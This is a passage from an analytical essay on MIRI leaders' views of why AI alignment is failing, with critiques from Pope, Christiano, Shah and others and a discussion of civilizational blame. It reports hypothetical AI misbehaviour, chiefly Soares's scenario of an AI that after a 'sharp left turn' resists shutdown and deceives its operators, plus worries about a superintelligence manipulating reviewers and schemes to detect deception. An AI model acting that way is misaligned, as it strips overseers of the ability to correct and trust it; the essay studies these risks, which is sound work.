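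This and his optimism about an AGI 200 years away together imply that humanity needs very roughly 30 to 200 years. Two centuries would change a great deal besides the state of alignment research. Still, the range means that he thought the problem was solvable and that humanity was a long way from solving it.

Yudkowsky also described a second, much shorter deadline. He said in the chat that the leading projects could not align their AGI "in the 2 years before the world ends", meaning the time between the first AGI and one built by somebody less careful. If AGI arrived 20 years later than expected, researchers would have 20 more years to prepare, but they might still have only about two years to work with an actual AGI.

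An example with invented numbers shows how a shortage of time, a hard problem and a failed research agenda differ. Suppose AGI is 15 years away and solving alignment takes a fixed amount of useful work. The field succeeds if the amount it does each year, multiplied by the number of years, reaches that total.

| Cause of failure | Units required | Units a year | Units done in 15 years | What would have helped |
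|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time shortage | 20 | 1 | 15 | Five more years |
| Problem hardness | 300 | 1 | 15 | Researchers 20 times as productive, or 285 more years |
| Agenda failure | 20 or 300 | 0 | 0 | A different agenda |

An outsider cannot tell the three cases apart. In each, alignment is unsolved after 15 years, though researchers may have published papers and honestly felt they were making progress. Counting the units does not help, because nobody knows how many a solution requires until someone has found the solution.

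Work can improve steadily without making any useful progress. In the 2021 discussion, a commenter imagined people trying to build a bridge to the moon. They could develop stronger metals and build taller towers, which would look like progress, but no metal would be strong enough to make the bridge work because the moon moves relative to the earth.

Bensinger's view was closest to problem hardness, though with a total well below 300. His remark about 2055 doesn't fit a mere time shortage, because 20 extra years would then be more than enough. His optimism about a 200-year wait is also inconsistent with a rate that stays at zero forever. But he doubted that concrete work on today's opaque networks would ever produce certain necessary abilities, so he may have thought the rate was close to zero for some existing research.

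Yudkowsky came closer to describing a rate of zero. In the chat he asked what other people were supposed to do about alignment research when he wasn't sure what to try himself. He had "a few stupid ideas" for machine learning experiments, but no trustworthy team to run large projects in secret. The problem may have been extremely hard, as he said, but in 2021 he was also held back by having no research plan he expected to work.

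The example also treats research as steady progress, with a little more done each year. Yudkowsky's textbook suggests it is more like a search for a few missing ideas. Suppose researchers have a 1 per cent chance each year of finding the crucial one. Starting from 2023, they would have an 11 per cent chance of finding it by 2035, a 28 per cent chance by 2055, and an 87 per cent chance within 200 years. Someone who believed these numbers would expect disaster in 2055 and be optimistic about a 200-year wait, as Bensinger was.

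Bensinger also wrote that no amount of failed work can rule out a brilliant new approach tomorrow. He thought uncertainty about the difficulty of alignment was perhaps the largest reason for hope. But he had seen enough obstacles and failed attempts to bet strongly against a miracle solution.

### Critics who think alignment is much easier

The argument so far depends on MIRI's leaders being right about how hard alignment is, and some people who know their arguments well think they are wrong. One is Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who studies how human values form and how developers might guide a similar process in AI. His *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) responds to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky argued that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Pope put the chance of doom at around 5 per cent.

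Pope thought that existing alignment methods would keep working as AI improved. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a system's answers and developers train it to give more of the kind that people prefer. Pope listed 11 ways in which researchers had tried to make AI more capable, such as giving networks access to their own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Most had not worked very well, and he argued that those that do work are usually compatible with current alignment methods. He expected any remaining problems to be "ordinary engineering challenges".

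Pope also disputed how alien an AI would be. Yudkowsky had described human minds as a tiny corner of the space of possible minds. Pope replied that the minds people could build soon occupy a very small part of that space, because few learning methods work well and developers train their systems mostly on human writing. He cited an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters by adjusting only 40 numbers. Pope took this as a sign that similar training produces similar networks. The experiment is weaker evidence that AIs would share our goals, since two people can understand the world similarly and want opposite things.

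He most directly attacked Soares and Yudkowsky's comparison of gradient descent with evolution, which he thought was almost irrelevant to AI. Evolution could adjust how people's brains learn and what they find rewarding, but it could not adjust their values directly. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so they could hardly have learned to value it. Gradient descent acts directly on a system's values and thinking, and the system will presumably learn during training what human values are.

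Yudkowsky used our liking for ice cream as an example of an unintended preference, since ice cream did not exist when our tastes evolved. Pope answered that people come to like ice cream because eating it triggers their reward circuits. He concluded that developers should simply not reward an AI for bad actions. He admitted that this isn't easy, because developers often use learned reward functions whose exact contents they don't know.

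In the discussion of Pope's *My Objections*, one reader asked whether his optimism would survive if someone deliberately rewarded an AI for bad actions. Such misuse is a real danger, but it doesn't support MIRI's claim that alignment is too hard even for developers who are trying. Yudkowsky offered to answer one point of Pope's choosing, and a reader complained that he was brushing off a critic who had engaged with his arguments in detail.

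Yudkowsky's list in *AGI Ruin* contains a better answer. Pope's evidence came from systems that were too weak to kill everyone, and Yudkowsky expected many of the worst problems to appear only in stronger ones. If so, both men should expect good results with current systems. Pope, however, thought AI's abilities had grown smoothly and would continue to. In that case the first dangerous system might not be very different from the last safe one, and developers would have had something close to a practice run. Much of the dispute about how hard alignment is concerns how large that difference will be.

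Some optimists overstate their case. In the comments on Bensinger's post, one person claimed that the mathematics of training on human feedback rules out an AI with its own agenda. Another replied that for a superhuman AI, the method amounts to letting it kill everybody and then telling it that this was bad. The first commenter insisted that the method provably learns to generalise from human feedback. But people can give feedback only on situations they have survived, and the disagreement is about what happens in situations where they can't give any.

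Steve Omohundro, who took part in the 2021 chat under his own name, was optimistic for a different reason. He put his hope in mathematical proof, because computers can check proofs with little computation and one early AI system could already prove 56 per cent of the theorems in a large online collection. He wanted hardware that would run AI software only with a proof that the software would stay within safe limits.

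Yudkowsky asked what such a theorem would have to prove. He argued that engineers can prove limits on the rounding errors in a network's arithmetic, but those errors weren't the lethal danger. They would need to prove something about what the system is trying to do in the outside world, and nobody knew how to find that among a vast number of unlabelled numbers. Omohundro gave the example of a rule that engineers can state exactly, that a robot butler must not leave the house. Omohundro agreed that people should stay well away from unconstrained AI agents until they understand them much better. This leaves unanswered Yudkowsky's objection that a safe, limited system can't stop someone else from building an unlimited one.

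Omohundro also thought current neural networks would be uncontrolled and dangerous if developers scaled them up unchanged, and he hoped the field would soon abandon them. Pope thought alignment needed no new paradigm. Both were more optimistic than Yudkowsky, but Omohundro agreed with MIRI that current methods were the wrong ones to build on.

If Pope is right, MIRI can't blame much of its failure on the difficulty of alignment, and its search for a replacement for gradient descent was a mistake in its research agenda.

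Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lacked evidence and relied on vague theoretical arguments, illustrated with long parables and analogies. A commenter objected that they were dismissing arguments just for not being empirical. Nobody can test a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet, so some reliance on theory is unavoidable. But the lack of tests also makes it hard to show that MIRI's leaders are wrong, which is a good reason for them to be less certain.

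In a passage that Bensinger quoted in 2023, Soares said his main reason for thinking alignment fairly difficult was his experience of working on it. But much of that experience came from MIRI's research. If MIRI was doing the wrong research, its slow progress is weak evidence that alignment would be as hard for people with a better approach.

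## What did MIRI's leaders hold against the rest of the alignment field?

Yudkowsky and Soares thought most of the field was working on problems that would not matter for superintelligence, and they did not think other researchers had a better approach. In the September 2021 chat, a guest asked Yudkowsky how he felt about the safety community and its recent growth, and he answered, "Very grim." He said that almost everybody was failing to engage with the hard central problems and was doing work that would predictably be useless with a superintelligence. He also said he learned nothing from their papers that he could not have said before they were written.

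Yudkowsky blamed the way researchers choose projects. He said they like projects that they know will succeed and lead to a publishable paper. Nobody can know in advance that an attempt on a deep unsolved problem will succeed, so this preference rules out the most important research before it begins. He didn't expect more money to help much, because he thought it just produced more low-quality work.

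This can happen even when researchers are hardworking and honest. A graduate student who spends three years on a problem that nobody knows how to start may finish with nothing to show an employer, while one who measures something small in an existing system will have a paper. If most people respond sensibly to that incentive, the field can grow quickly and still neglect its central problem.

One reader of the published chat suggested offering perhaps $5 million each to winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, to work on AI safety for a year. This would bring in talented people who don't need to publish another paper. But they would still have to choose a problem, and Yudkowsky had just said that he wasn't sure what to try.

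A guest in the chat objected that Yudkowsky was underestimating small problems, since people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky replied that the guest probably expected AGI to come later and alignment to be easier than he did. He expected people to end up facing an opaque system that would kill everyone if they made it more powerful, with a pile of papers on small problems to help them. So his verdict on the field depends partly on how soon he expects AGI and how hard he thinks alignment is. If alignment is a series of ordinary engineering challenges, as Pope thinks, progress should look roughly like a pile of small results.

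### The people he praised

Yudkowsky made a few exceptions, including Christiano and Chris Olah. He considered Christiano's foundational ideas wrong but worth attempting. He thought Olah's work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, was on a path to something important but would achieve "far too little far too late". He expected that when AGI arrived, researchers would be able to point to an interesting pattern somewhere in the network, but everyone would need to know whether the AGI was plotting to kill them.

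He also praised Stuart Armstrong for helping to formalise the shutdown problem, which is how to build an AI that will let people switch it off and won't manipulate them into doing so. As far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had solved it. Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI, had contributed quantilization. A quantilizer picks at random from the better actions open to it instead of always taking the one that scores highest, which might be something extreme that its designers never considered. Yudkowsky counted this among the useful notions MIRI's people had come up with "here and there".

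He credited these people mainly for working on the right problems. He thought Christiano was wrong and Olah's work would come too late, and Armstrong's problem was still unsolved. This standard favors MIRI, because it also gives MIRI credit for its own failed research. But it is a reasonable way to judge research that will probably fail, if the judge is right about which problems matter.

### "Death by problem not assailed"

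Soares made the charge in more detail in two posts in mid-2022. In the earlier one, he complained that many people thought he was pessimistic because he considered alignment extraordinarily difficult, which he called "flatly false". He thought alignment was a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, perhaps somewhat harder than physics because intelligence is more complicated, or perhaps easier because we can observe our own minds. He was pessimistic because he saw almost nobody working on the hard parts.

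He called the hard part the "sharp left turn". He expected that at some point an AI's abilities would start to carry over to subjects far outside its training, such as bioengineering and human psychology, but that its good behaviour would not.

He imagined a company called OpenMind that trains an AI in video games and simulations. The AI pursues the goals its operators describe in English, lets certain characters remove it from a game, avoids strip-mining in Minecraft, and gives good answers to questions about moral dilemmas. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then the AI becomes much more capable. It starts trying to avoid shutdown, and it deceives its operators when that is useful.

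Soares gave a reason to expect an AI to become more capable without coming to share its developers' goals. Training on many different tasks leads an AI to the same ways of thinking accurately, because those work everywhere, but nothing similar moves its goals towards the ones its developers wanted. Being switched off would also interfere with almost any goal, so better reasoning would tend to weaken a trained habit of accepting shutdown.

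In the later post, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares considered whether each research proposal he knew about dealt with this problem. His rough count follows.

| Soares's judgement | Number of approaches | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to solve part of the hard problem | About 3 | Research supported by MIRI |
| Might help with the core problem if it succeeded far beyond his expectations | 1 or 2 | John Wentworth's search for concepts that any capable mind would share; very ambitious interpretability |
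| Might make AI slightly safer if other research solved the core problem | About 2 | Existing interpretability work; Armstrong's work on extending an AI's goals to new situations |
| Assumes the problem away or tries to avoid it | 9 or more | Training AI to be truthful; dividing AI into many limited services |

Soares summed up his forecast as "death by problem not assailed". He was slightly encouraged by how many approaches had some bearing on the hard problem, but few people were pursuing the ones he liked, and even Wentworth was mostly working on something else.

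All the approaches in the top row had MIRI's support. Soares said this was no coincidence, because MIRI funded or offered to fund most of the researchers he thought were doing novel work on the problem. MIRI was being consistent, but this also meant that the same people set the standard, judged who met it and funded those who did.

He also acknowledged that he had written most of the post as conversations with imaginary versions of other researchers, that he was probably misrepresenting them, and that he had not checked most of the conversations with them. His survey also left out some work. One reader claimed to have designed an agent that provably wouldn't try to kill everyone if its designers set one parameter high enough, and was baffled that almost nobody discussed it. The reader admitted that the design was far too demanding to run as it stood.

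Soares's forecast also seems inconsistent with some of his other statements. By January 2024 he thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence, which does not fit well with seeing it as a normal scientific problem. He may have changed his mind, but even in 2022 he thought the research he liked best would take about a century, at the pace of the previous decade, to produce the necessary understanding of minds. He hoped that early breakthroughs would speed it up, or that one of 50 people would succeed where three to six had not. So he was also saying that time was short, and he blamed the field for making the shortage worse.

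### How Soares objected to one plan

One of the plans Soares rejected was eliciting latent knowledge. Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, had published a report on it, and Soares discussed a version that he attributed to Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher. In this version, developers would train a second system alongside the AI to report what the AI knows. If the AI started to think about deceiving people, the second system would reveal this. A third system would use the information to bring out the bad behaviour, so that the developers could train it away before the AI became dangerous.

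Soares asked what would happen when the AI took its sharp left turn, since its new abilities might not come from gradient descent. Humans advanced their technology through culture, without needing their genes to change, and an AI might improve in a similar way. The developers might then be unable to correct it quickly by further training.

The second system might also stop understanding the AI. Soares compared this to scientists scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. The scientists work out what the animals are seeing, and plan to replace the hunger instinct once the animals are clever enough to eat for the sake of reproduction. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and the scientists can't interpret its thoughts about topology with their tools.

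Soares thought the second system could probably understand such an alien mind only if it was extremely capable too, in which case it might have taken a sharp left turn of its own. The developers would then need a way to keep the second system honest, which is the kind of problem they had built it to solve.

He concluded that the plan assumes AI gets most of its abilities from "the slow grind of gradient descent". If that is true, the developers can check and correct the AI after each small improvement, and the second system never has to make a great leap. Christiano similarly saw no foreseeable way of building AI that would require good behaviour to survive a sudden jump from low to high intelligence, because developers would keep training the system as its intelligence gradually increased. So Soares's objection holds if there is a sharp left turn, but people who don't expect one can reasonably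 say they have not missed the hard part.

Other people accepted that there was a hard part but had chosen not to work on it directly. Soares had criticised a proposal to make AI truthful, arguing that nobody knew how to keep a very capable AI pointed at any chosen goal, let alone one as subtle as truth. A co-author of the proposal replied that it was never meant to solve the hard part, but that it might leave society better prepared and might attract talented people whose work would turn out to overlap with alignment. The co-author didn't yet see the hard part clearly and feared that a premature attempt would miss the point, so preferred to build up related knowledge and return to the hard part periodically.

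This is a good defence of one researcher's choice, but it is less reassuring if nearly everyone makes it. The co-author agreed that the field would be healthier if more people aimed at the central problems.

Yudkowsky's explanation of why people avoid those problems does not fit Armstrong well. By 2022 Armstrong was working with image classifiers, AI systems that sort pictures into categories. In one test, the system had learned from pictures of faces with words written on them that always matched the expressions. Armstrong and his colleagues wanted it to notice that it could be relying on either the expression or the word, and to ask a person what to do when it saw a smiling face with "SAD" written on it. Soares thought this work was worth doing but of little help to him in understanding how to direct a superintelligence.

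Armstrong said that he and his colleagues had turned to practical experiments after many years of work, because they had concluded that philosophy and mathematics had run their course, at least for the time being. Although the project might look from outside like the sort of safe, publishable work that Yudkowsky complained about, they took it up after trying larger problems.

### What Christiano conceded and denied

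Christiano had conceded a good deal in his reply to Yudkowsky, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a few weeks before Soares's survey. He thought many projects meant to help with alignment made no progress on the key difficulties, and he also blamed people's attraction to whatever was most tractable. He wrote that relatively few researchers were effectively focused on the technical problems that mattered most for human survival.

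He added that researchers in other fields often choose problems just within reach. People chose to work on alignment because it was important, without making sure it was solvable, so they are especially tempted to work on something easier.

But Christiano did not think Yudkowsky was a good judge of which research was hopeless. Yudkowsky often found a flaw in one way of carrying out an idea, such as using interpretability tools in training, and became pessimistic about the whole idea. Christiano pointed out that future researchers can choose a different way. To show that a line of research will fail, a critic must address its strongest existing version and explain why people won't overcome the remaining difficulties as they learn more. Christiano thought Yudkowsky had not done this and was mostly ignorant of the current state of interpretability.

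Yudkowsky had also treated MIRI's *AGI Ruin* as evidence against the field. As Christiano described the argument, nobody else could have written such a list, which suggested that other people were unlikely to contribute much. Christiano answered that writing one had not been a priority for them. He said the Alignment Research Center's report on eliciting latent knowledge described at least ten difficulties as serious as the 20 or so technical ones in Yudkowsky's list, and about half of them were not on his list. So at least one group outside MIRI had been looking hard for reasons its own plans might fail.

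### Shah's doubts about the confidence

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised new research for a newsletter, pressed Yudkowsky on similar points in late 2021. Shah hoped that AI could help with alignment research before it could cause extinction. Yudkowsky thought this sounded plausible only because it was vague. He argued that an AI capable of handing over a complete method for building a safe superintelligence would already be dangerous. An AI that helped people review the literature would be safe, but he didn't think it would save anybody. If literature reviews could do that, he said, people should try to spend $50 million on them immediately.

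Shah meant something in between, AI that helps people translate the inner workings of other AI systems into human concepts. Yudkowsky said this had always been part of the plan. He expected it to give people stronger evidence that their AI was planning to kill them, but no way to change its plans. Shah suggested that people could use what they learned to search for bad behaviour and train against it. The two did not settle whether that would work.

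Yudkowsky's confidence puzzled Shah most. Shah usually agreed that people would need to solve a given problem to guarantee safety, but he didn't see why they were almost certain to die if they left it unsolved. An AI that learned good behaviour in easy, safe situations might or might not keep it in dangerous ones, and Shah saw no strong reason to expect either result.

Yudkowsky replied that when people say what they expect to happen, they usually describe their best case, and that reality is usually worse than their worst case. This is a good reason to distrust optimistic plans, but it is far from proof that all of them will fail.

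### Cancer and ageing

Some of the anger at Yudkowsky's verdict came from people who thought he was judging them for failing at a task they shared with him. The alignment researcher Adam Shimi, protesting at the dismissal of other people's work, compared the two sides to researchers who disagree about how to treat cancer. Another commenter suggested that Yudkowsky saw the problem as ageing, and that a crowd of people had said they agreed with him about ageing and then proposed curing cancer with radiotherapy.

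This explains how Yudkowsky could dismiss good work. A method that makes today's AI systems more reliable may be useful and well tested and still fail on a superintelligence, just as a cancer treatment may save many lives and still do nothing to stop ageing.

Shimi replied that people who work on ageing use ordinary methods too. He thought researchers such as Christiano were trying to solve the core problems with ideas based on current machine learning. So we can't tell from somebody's tools alone whether they are avoiding the hard problem. We have to ask what they could do if their research succeeded, as Soares tried to do in his survey.

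### Does the charge depend on MIRI's own failure?

Part of the criticism came from MIRI's own research. Yudkowsky told Shah that much of his reason for thinking that corrigibility runs against the nature of capable agents was that MIRI had worked on particular problems in the area and found nothing that pointed the other way. Soares said MIRI had hoped to show that the conflict between corrigibility and effective planning was only superficial, but "We failed." This experience gave both men a reason to think that simple training would not make an AI corrigible, and therefore that people who relied on it were overlooking something.

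Christiano thought MIRI's leaders had learned much less from the experience than they supposed. Society had spent very little effort on alignment, and he doubted that MIRI could make significant progress on most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. He therefore thought we learn little about how hard a problem is when MIRI fails to solve it. Soares gave this view some support by writing that he had tried to solve alignment himself for a few years and "wasn't all that good at it".

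The complaint that researchers prefer tractable problems doesn't depend on the rest of Yudkowsky's case. Christiano agreed with it but rejected much of the rest. The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) made a similar complaint but was much more hopeful. It described aligning superhuman AI as a solvable machine-learning problem that the field was not on track to solve. It argued that current methods rely on human supervision, and that people won't be able to supervise superhuman systems reliably. The essay accepted an estimate of about 300 full-time technical safety researchers worldwide and called for a far more serious effort.

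A reader can agree that the field neglects important problems without agreeing that current methods are hopeless or that MIRI chose the right alternative.

MIRI's own history also shows that Yudkowsky's explanation is incomplete. The staff of its private 2017 programme were free to work on problems that might yield no paper, yet the project that most excited Soares still largely failed. Pressure to publish may explain why researchers avoid hard problems, but researchers without that pressure can still have no idea how to solve them.

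### What success with present systems would show

Good results with existing AI can't settle the dispute, because Soares and Yudkowsky both expected them. Soares predicted that they would give people a false sense of security. He was not reassured by an AI that answers moral questions as well as it answers other questions. Chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, he wrote, but that doesn't mean much smarter chimpanzees would be more willing to give up their hunger to spread their genes.

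Soares applied a similar standard to interpretability, which he strongly supported. He thought it would solve the hard problem only if the tools still worked on difficult concepts in an AI that had taken its sharp left turn, if people could direct that kind of AI towards a chosen goal, and if the tools gave them enough understanding to do it. Finding a hidden goal in a present-day model is real progress, and would have been worthwhile even on Soares's view, but it doesn't show that the same tools would work on a mind far more capable than the people using them.

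The same gap affects AI-assisted alignment research. Christiano expected AI to propose ideas, find problems in them and suggest improvements well before it became catastrophically dangerous. He also thought that in almost every field, checking research is much easier than producing it. If being able to check AI's ideas lets people use them, that supports his view for systems at that level of ability.

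Yudkowsky's doubts were about a later stage. When a guest in the 2021 chat suggested that people could check an AI's arguments and proofs, Yudkowsky answered that an untrustworthy superintelligence could fool them, or even manipulate them through the text. He said people would need to know that it was aligned before they dared to read its arguments. In reply to a related claim in *AGI Ruin*, Christiano argued that researchers can study deception in advance and, if they solve it in weaker systems, can then study the problems that deception would have hidden.

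Soares anticipated the complaint that nothing could prove him wrong. He admitted that people who were sceptical of his view would probably stay sceptical until it was too late, because most of the advance evidence he expected had already arrived. He said that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, or watching AI pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn. He couldn't say exactly which levels and only hoped to recognise them when he saw them.

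Christiano proposed a test that could be run before anyone builds a superintelligence. He argued that if the previous 20 years had given Yudkowsky good evidence for his way of thinking about AI, Yudkowsky should be able to predict new developments better than people who think differently. Christiano offered to make competing predictions on any questions that Yudkowsky thought would show this advantage, and expected to do slightly better than him.

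## How much of the blame fell on civilization?

Yudkowsky and Soares blamed alignment researchers for choosing the wrong problems. Yudkowsky also thought humanity was putting too little effort into surviving, which a few hundred researchers do not decide. He still insisted that the trouble was mainly technical. He was comparing our society with a better one, and whether his views were consistent depends on how much better it was.

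### Why a society might leave an obvious problem unsolved

In *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017), the opening chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky asked when an outsider can reasonably claim to know better than the experts in charge. His example was the Bank of Japan, which he thought had cost the country trillions of dollars by creating too little money. He was not an economist and had taken the criticism from economics blogs. A friend asked how he could claim to know the bank was wrong.

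Yudkowsky argued that mistakes can persist when nobody gains by correcting them. When a share price is wrong, thousands of traders can make money by correcting it, so he would not trust himself to spot an error they had missed. Nobody can make money by correcting the Bank of Japan. Only the bank controls Japan's money supply, and its governors get no bonus when the economy grows. An investor who sees a mistake in the bank's policy cannot profit from it, because share prices already reflect it. The bank can therefore keep making the mistake for years, even if famous economists have explained it and the government has pressed the bank to stop.

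The bank later began printing huge amounts of money, and Yudkowsky reported that the economy then grew by 2.3 per cent, reversing a downward trend. *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* disputes the example and argues that the error undermines a key point of the book. Someone who accepts this criticism can still believe that institutions make serious mistakes, but should be more cautious about the ability of outsiders, including Yudkowsky in the case of AI, to recognise them.

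His thesis of civilizational inadequacy is weaker than its name suggests. He wrote that in a case like the Bank of Japan, we shouldn't be surprised to find the experts getting it wrong, but that it also would have been no surprise to find them competent. So the thesis is a reason not to assume that somebody sensible is already dealing with a problem, but it doesn't make it nearly certain that nobody will.

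Later in the book, Yudkowsky sorted the causes of such failures into three groups. The people making a decision may gain little by getting it right. They may be unable to tell which of many warnings to trust. Or everyone may be stuck in an arrangement that nobody can improve by acting alone, as when scientists need to publish in prestigious journals to get jobs and the journals prefer new discoveries to checks on old ones.

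Yudkowsky illustrated this with newborns who cannot digest food and must be fed through a vein. For decades, American hospitals gave them a formula whose fat came from soybean oil. In a trial he cited, 18 of 49 babies on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 4 of 42 on fish oil. In 2012, only one American hospital could provide a better formula, and selling it across state lines was illegal. Nobody wanted this result. According to *Details Of The Infant Fish Oil Story*, Europe used a fish-oil product, and a pharmacist named Kathleen Gura did more than anyone else to get it approved in the United States. The system did correct itself, though years late, and Yudkowsky did not expect a superintelligence to leave people time for that.

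AI developers also have more at stake personally than the governors of the Bank of Japan, who lose little if the economy shrinks. A developer whose AI kills everyone dies too, so developers who believed Yudkowsky's warnings would have an excellent reason to stop. He thought many would go ahead because they found AGI exciting or profitable and did not expect it to destroy the world. If they are right that it won't, they aren't neglecting anything the situation plainly requires. The charge of civilizational inadequacy therefore depends on the technical claims about how dangerous AGI is.

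### "Technical difficulties"

When Yudkowsky blamed "technical difficulties" in the 2021 chat, he meant they were too great for any plausible level of coordination to overcome. He thought even a handful of cooperating governments would not save anyone if they were unwilling to start nuclear wars over AI.

One guest asked why a few cooperating AI projects could not build an aligned AGI and use it to stop everyone else. Yudkowsky said this was too hard. An AGI able to stop the next group would have to be very powerful and work in dangerous areas, and he did not think anyone could align one in the two years or less before the next group caught up.

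A guest asked why anybody would build an unaligned AGI, since nobody really wants one. Yudkowsky's answer was almost entirely about people. He imagined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, building AGI first. If no government immediately stole the code and ran it with more computing power, another developer would catch up in about a year. If that developer was Anthropic, it might hold back as well. But two years later the technology would start to reach Facebook's AI researchers, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies stealing it from one another, and he didn't see how the world could survive that.

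Yudkowsky called the problem technical because alignment would take more than two years, but he based the two-year limit on a forecast about theft, imitation and recklessness. If companies and governments could keep the code secure for 30 years, developers might have that long to align it.

Later in the chat, Yudkowsky described one cause of the spread in terms similar to those in his book. He treated the time left before AGI as a shared resource that researchers use up. Publishing a result brings AGI closer for everyone, and also releasing the code or the trained model brings it closer still, but each step earns the researcher more prestige. He thought it was futile to ask everybody to act against their incentives, so he wanted laboratories to let researchers keep discoveries secret and still get promotions and high salaries.

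This explanation and its remedy, secrecy, are both social. Yudkowsky did not expect secrecy to be enough, because it would only give developers more time, and they would still need a way to align their AI.

Yudkowsky also added a note before the published transcript because the AI researcher Andrew Critch had reminded him that people who think coordination is impossible won't try it. He wrote that at least some leaders at places like DeepMind and Anthropic seemed to prefer coordinating to destroying the world. He was pessimistic about what would happen once the technology had spread beyond them.

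### How much better would society have to be?

Suppose somebody dies of an infection in a village without antibiotics. We will blame the infection if we compare the village with a neighboring one that has no antibiotics either, and the village's poverty if we compare it with a town that has a good hospital. Both explanations are true, and the choice between them depends on the comparison.

Between 2021 and 2023, Yudkowsky described several ways in which society might handle AI better, and said what he expected to follow.

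| What society does | Year of the statement | What Yudkowsky expected |
|---|---|---|
| A handful of governments cooperate but will not start nuclear wars over AI | 2021 | Somebody else builds AGI 3 months to 2 years later |
| DeepMind and Anthropic both hold back | 2022 | Facebook's researchers destroy the world about a year later |
| Governments make an effort on the scale of the Second World War | 2021 | Humanity starts to gain significant time |
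| Governments enforce a worldwide halt and accept some risk of nuclear war | 2023 | Humanity has a chance |
| Half of new string theorists work on alignment instead, and there is a written plan | 2022 | Many such worlds die anyway |

Everyone would still die even with the improvements in the first two rows, so Yudkowsky blamed the difficulty of alignment there. The improvements in the other rows would make a real difference, so society deserves part of the blame in those comparisons.

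Bensinger gave one reason why modest improvements would achieve so little. As he understood Yudkowsky's view, an AGI project had a real chance only if it was adequate in six respects at once, and a tiny chance otherwise. On that view, a society could become considerably more careful about AI without becoming much safer.

Yudkowsky made the estimate about the Second World War in a discussion with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher. Ngo asked how seriously governments would have to take AI before various protective measures became plausible, and suggested benchmarks including the Apollo programme and the two world wars. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would not even approach the effort of the Second World War before the world ended.

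Yudkowsky later became somewhat more hopeful because another researcher, Carl Shulman, pointed out that chips have only one supply chain, which depends on a single maker of the machines that print them. Governments might therefore be able to control AI chips with only as much cooperation as there was in the First World War. This argument put more of the blame on society, because a smaller improvement in society would now have been enough to help, though Yudkowsky learned nothing new about alignment from it.

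The last row comes from *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, in which Yudkowsky wrote that solving such a problem on the first try is difficult. So not all the blame could fall on our civilization, even when compared with a very sane one.

Bensinger gave a similar answer in 2023. A commenter had listed "we're almost certainly screwed, whatever we do" and "we might be screwed, but not if we get our act together" as separate views, and guessed that Yudkowsky held the first. Bensinger replied that he and Yudkowsky thought both were right, though humanity would have to get its act together in a massive way. The two views contradict each other if taken literally, but they make sense together if "whatever we do" covers only the things that people are at all likely to do.

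### Does "Death With Dignity" contradict itself?

The April 2022 post seems to contradict itself in the same way. Yudkowsky wrote that the problem wasn't primarily a social and political one of getting people to listen. Yet he wrote that humanity wasn't going to "even try very hard" to solve alignment, and that he was sad that Earth steers thousands of brilliant young people into theoretical physics instead.

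He could consistently think that one change would be almost useless and another would be valuable. The first was for DeepMind and Anthropic to listen to the warnings and hold back, in which case he expected somebody else to destroy the world slightly later. The second was for a whole planet to make a real effort by identifying the hard problems correctly and assigning thousands of its most talented people to them.

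Yudkowsky also imagined a researcher at DeepMind who finds signs that an AI might be planning to deceive its operators. The managers ask what they can do, and the researcher says nobody knows. The managers decide to carry on, partly because they aren't certain the danger is real and partly because other AGI projects are close behind.

The managers in this story do listen, but they lack a method for building an AI that won't deceive them, which is a technical problem. One reason nobody has found such a method may be that too few talented people have looked for one. Yudkowsky could therefore call the problem technical and partly blame society for the lack of a solution without contradicting himself.

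The post included a way to measure such partial improvements. Yudkowsky defined "dignity" in terms of the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival (the chance of surviving divided by the chance of dying), so each doubling of the odds adds one point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity starts with a 0.1 per cent chance of survival. If putting more talented people on the problem adds three points, the chance rises to about 0.8 per cent. If better research methods add three more, it rises to about 6 per cent. Reaching an even chance would take about ten points in all.

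By this measure, a better society is worth having even if everyone in it will probably still die. The measure also doesn't require naming a single cause of the likely disaster, since social and technical failures can each account for some of the missing points.

Two months later, Yudkowsky ended *AGI Ruin* with a longer complaint about civilization. He wrote that there was no plan for surviving AGI, while worlds that survive would, he thought, have had a written, public plan for decades. In those worlds, ordinary brilliant people often point out dangers that might kill everyone, and others respond with a solution or a reason not to worry. People on Earth shrug and ask how anyone can be sure. Yudkowsky objected that humanity was leaving it to "one tired guy with health problems" to point out lethal problems.

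However, the plan he wanted was partly technical. He thought the first AGI project would need to carry out a "pivotal act", an action large enough to prevent anybody else from building an AGI that destroys the world. His usual example, which he said he did not advocate, was destroying all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He argued that only a very powerful AI could do something like this, and that such an AI would be extremely hard to align. If society could stop dangerous AI projects by ordinary means, nobody would need a pivotal act, and developers might need to align only weaker systems.

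In the discussion of *AGI Ruin*, one commenter replied that many alignment researchers do not expect a single project to get far enough ahead for a pivotal act. They expect AI to become dangerous more gradually, with plenty of early evidence and perhaps some smaller disasters. Survival would then depend on people catching failures early and on the safer projects keeping their lead. For someone who expects this, the lack of a plan for a pivotal act is little evidence that civilization isn't trying. But the commenter agreed that many people had not thought about how to ensure success overall.

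### Strong claims about AI and weak claims about people

In April 2023, two critics made almost opposite complaints about Bensinger's list of ten reasons to expect disaster. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major donor to AI safety work, thought MIRI's argument was almost more about sociology than computer science. MIRI seemed to him to assume that people would react too late, refuse to give up rewards to reduce the risk, and fail to coordinate. He thought this was a large part of why people found the argument overconfident, since they don't believe anyone can predict society.

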